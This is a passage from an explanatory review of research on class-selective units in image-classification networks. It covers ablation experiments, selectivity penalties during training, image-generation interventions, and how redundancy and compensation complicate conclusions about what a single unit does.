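|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

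Bau and colleagues chose these units by their importance, not by their selectivity. The result shows that a small group of units is critical for each class, but not that the group is selective for the class. The 365 lists of 20 units have 7,300 places, so the average unit is on the lists of about 14 classes, which suggests that many of the units are not selective for a single class. Removing the ski resort units must also have hurt other scenes, because overall accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, which equals the loss of about two and a half whole classes.

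Bau and colleagues found that units among the four most important for each of several scenes match labelled concepts more closely than units that are important for one scene or none. A snow unit, for example, helps the network recognise ski resorts and other snowy places.

The remaining units may still carry information about the class even when accuracy falls to near chance. Bau and colleagues left all other weights unchanged. If the ski resort score became too low for the network ever to choose that class, balanced accuracy would drop to 50% even if the other 492 units could still separate ski resorts from everything else. Retraining the later layers after the removal would show how much of the information was left.

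### Removing groups chosen for their selectivity

A more direct test of selectivity is to choose units by how selective they are, remove them together and measure the effect on the classes they prefer. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues took a step towards this in 2018. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they confirmed that selectivity does not predict the effect of removing single units, but their results from removing several units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

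In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues removed growing numbers of units from each of ResNet-50's four stages, either starting with the most class-selective units or in random order. Random removal did more damage in the first three stages, but removing the most selective units first did more in the last. The units in that stage are the most selective and the closest to the output, and later layers are least able to compensate for class information lost there. The measurements again concern overall accuracy, so selective units in the earlier stages may still matter for particular classes.

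Removing units that prefer broad categories has produced clearer effects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks trained without labels. The training makes features similar for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images. These networks developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing the units for one category caused recognition problems specific to that category, which is good evidence that the network relied on them.

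*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Topo-Omni, a model that handles several kinds of input and whose selective units cluster on a simulated sheet, somewhat as they do in the brain. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision component impaired face recognition, and the paper concludes that these units are necessary for it. However, Topo-Omni is very different from an ordinary classifier, and its grouping of similar units may also concentrate a function in one place more than usual.

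Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, also removed selective units, but to see how well a layer's remaining features could predict the responses of human brain regions to photographs. They identified units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in 35 trained networks, convolutional and otherwise. A face unit, for example, had to respond clearly more to faces than to each of five other kinds of image. Leaving out all the selective units hardly affected the predictions, whereas using only the selective units made them much worse.

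This result is about predicting brain activity, not the network's own ability to recognise faces. Unlike Bau and colleagues, Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted a new prediction model after each removal, so the remaining units could compensate. This made removal less likely to have a large effect. Their experiment shows that the selective units held little relevant information that the rest of the layer lacked, but not whether the network's later layers used those units.

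Researchers found very different selective units in the same network when they used two standard sets of test images. The results of a removal experiment may therefore depend on which images were used to find the units.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos tested in 2020 whether networks need class selectivity at all. The class selectivity index is differentiable, which means that training can work out how a small change in each weight would alter it. They therefore added it to the training objective:

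loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity index)

They averaged the index over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. They left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

Reducing selectivity had these effects on three combinations of network and dataset (Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet):

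| Network and dataset | Average index divided by | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | falls by about 2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | falls by 0.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | falls by about 1% |

In the ResNet-18, the average index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 at the setting with the best accuracy, and to 0.12 at the setting where accuracy had returned to normal. A unit with an index of 0.35 responds on average about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the other classes, compared with about 1.3 times for a unit with an index of 0.12. Accuracy fell increasingly as the index dropped below 0.10.

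Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Even the weakest reward lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%. Silencing units on most images would also produce a high selectivity index, so Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the reward had done this. It had not, since most units still responded to at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped.

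A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which treats two layers as identical if one is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. By this measure, penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the features. Second, they searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed much the same, so the penalised networks could still have represented classes in combinations of units in those layers.

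The index can also fall without the unit becoming worse at distinguishing classes. If a unit's mean response is 2 for its preferred class and 1 for the others, its index is 0.33. Adding 10 to every response lowers the index to 0.04, but the unit distinguishes the classes as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 10. Such shifts do not affect canonical correlation analysis, so they cannot explain the differences measured with it. But the analysis does not show how much of the fall in the index came from real changes in what the units respond to.

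These experiments are strong evidence that small and medium-sized networks can classify well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. They do not rule out that a normal network uses its selective units, even though another solution was available. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity also affects robustness. Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of an image, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial examples.

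### The first epochs of training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive and colleagues looked for an answer in the training process, because class selectivity in the first three stages of ResNet-50 rises sharply at the start of training and then falls.

The ablations were run on networks saved at different epochs, with accuracy put on a common scale because a barely trained network has little accuracy to lose. In the network's first and third stages, removing the most selective units did more harm early in training than later, while the harm from random removal stayed roughly constant. The pattern was less clear in the second stage. Random removal did more harm than removing the selective units at every epoch, so even early in training, when the selective units mattered more, they were not more important than other units.

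Ranadive and colleagues then penalized class selectivity in the network's early and middle stages, starting at different points in training. When the penalty applied from the beginning, the finished network was significantly less accurate than one trained without it. When the penalty started at epoch 5, accuracy was about the same as without it. They conclude that class-selective units help at the start of training and that those in a finished network are mostly left over from that phase.

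Their explanation is more speculative. In the first few epochs, the features of the first stage closely resemble those of the last stage and the output layer, which suggests that the network behaves almost linearly. Early layers may then learn crude signs of a class that later layers pass on, partly through the shortcuts around layers in ResNets. These signs would become unnecessary as the later layers learn better features.

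The harm from an early penalty fits this account, but a network may be sensitive to any strong penalty in its first epochs, whether or not it targets class selectivity. The result also seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that a penalty throughout training improved a ResNet-18. The two studies used different networks and datasets and penalized different layers, so it isn't clear which difference reverses the effect.

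### Changing one unit and generating an image

Instead of removing a unit, a researcher can change its response and see what change in the image would correspond to it. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, did this for the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50. They used StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates realistic images of all the ImageNet classes from a list of numbers called a style code. The method has four steps:

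1. Generate 5,000 images for each of several classes, run them through the classifier, and fit a linear regression that predicts an image's style code from the classifier's responses.
2. Take a new image and record the layer's responses to it.
3. Vary one unit between the lowest and highest values it normally takes, leaving the others unchanged, and turn each set of responses into a style code and then an image.
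4. Measure how the images change, using a segmentation model that marks nine features such as the eyes and tongue.

Wehrheim and colleagues measure the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each of nine features, giving 45 numbers per image. They summarise the changes a unit causes with a score that is 1 if the unit alters only one of these numbers and 0 if it alters all of them equally. A unit that changed the areas of three features by the same amount and left the other six areas unchanged would score 0.63 over the nine areas. The method can therefore search thousands of units for those that correspond to one nameable feature, without a person having to look at every image.

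This method intervenes on the unit but does not test whether the classifier depends on it. The regression learns which image features correlate with the unit's responses, and the generator produces images with those features. If a unit's response rises with the size of a dog's ears, the ears will grow in the images even if the output layer gives the unit almost no weight. Varying one unit alone can also produce a combination of responses that no real photograph would cause, and the regression may be unreliable for such combinations.

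### Redundancy and compensation

Ablating units one at a time can fail to show that a feature is essential if more than one unit carries it. Suppose units A and B both respond with 1 to wheels, and a unit in the next layer fires if A + B exceeds 0.5. Removing either A or B leaves a sum of 1, so the next unit still fires, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect wheels. Adding up the effects of the single ablations would therefore give zero, even though the network depends completely on the feature.

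Real networks probably have this kind of redundancy. AlexNet, for example, has 15 units for dogs in pool5. It may also be greatest for the features that matter most. Dropout encourages redundancy by silencing random units during training, so a network that keeps a feature in only one unit will often lose it. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of AlexNet's conv5 units at a time and found that removing any single unit afterwards did far less damage to the class it affected most. Dissection also identified fewer interpretable units in conv5, while conv4 units became more important to single classes. Some of the specialisation had moved to conv4, so a study of conv5 alone would have missed it.

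Removing units in groups helps, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Ranking units by their individual effects can miss two that duplicate each other, as in the wheel example, where both units would rank at the bottom.

The rest of a network can also compensate after a removal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this in language models, where later components partly make up for the loss of an earlier one, by an amount that varies between inputs. They draw a parallel with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so the immediate disruption does not show that the region is indispensable for singing.

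Ablation can exaggerate a unit's importance because it gives later layers a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from the missing information. The damage also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that fixing units at their average response did more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that zero is a common response for many units, while their average may be rare.

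### From a loss of accuracy to a unit's role

Hu and colleagues distinguish several steps between finding a selective unit and explaining how a network works. Selectivity shows that the unit contains information about a class. This makes the unit a candidate for an explanation, but the idea that single units are the right place to look is still a hypothesis. An intervention is needed to show that later layers use the information. If accuracy then drops, the unit is causally relevant, but the drop doesn't show what the unit does.

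They cite Morcos and colleagues and the preprint by Dipani and Ratan Murty as evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. The Morcos citation holds for overall performance but not for single classes. The preprint fits the claim only loosely, because its removal experiment tests predictions of brain responses.

Removing the bed unit hurts recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels, which shows that the unit is relevant to these classes but doesn't establish its role. It might signal that a bed is present, or it might respond to bedding or to soft furnishings in general, which are also plentiful in both places. Hu and colleagues advise working out where the competing explanations make different predictions. If the unit signals beds, removing it should do most harm on photographs where a bed is visible, and little on photographs of bedrooms that show only a wardrobe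 and curtains. Once the bed in a photograph is covered, removing the unit should also make hardly any further difference. If the unit responds to soft furnishings, the curtains would still activate it, and removing it would still matter.
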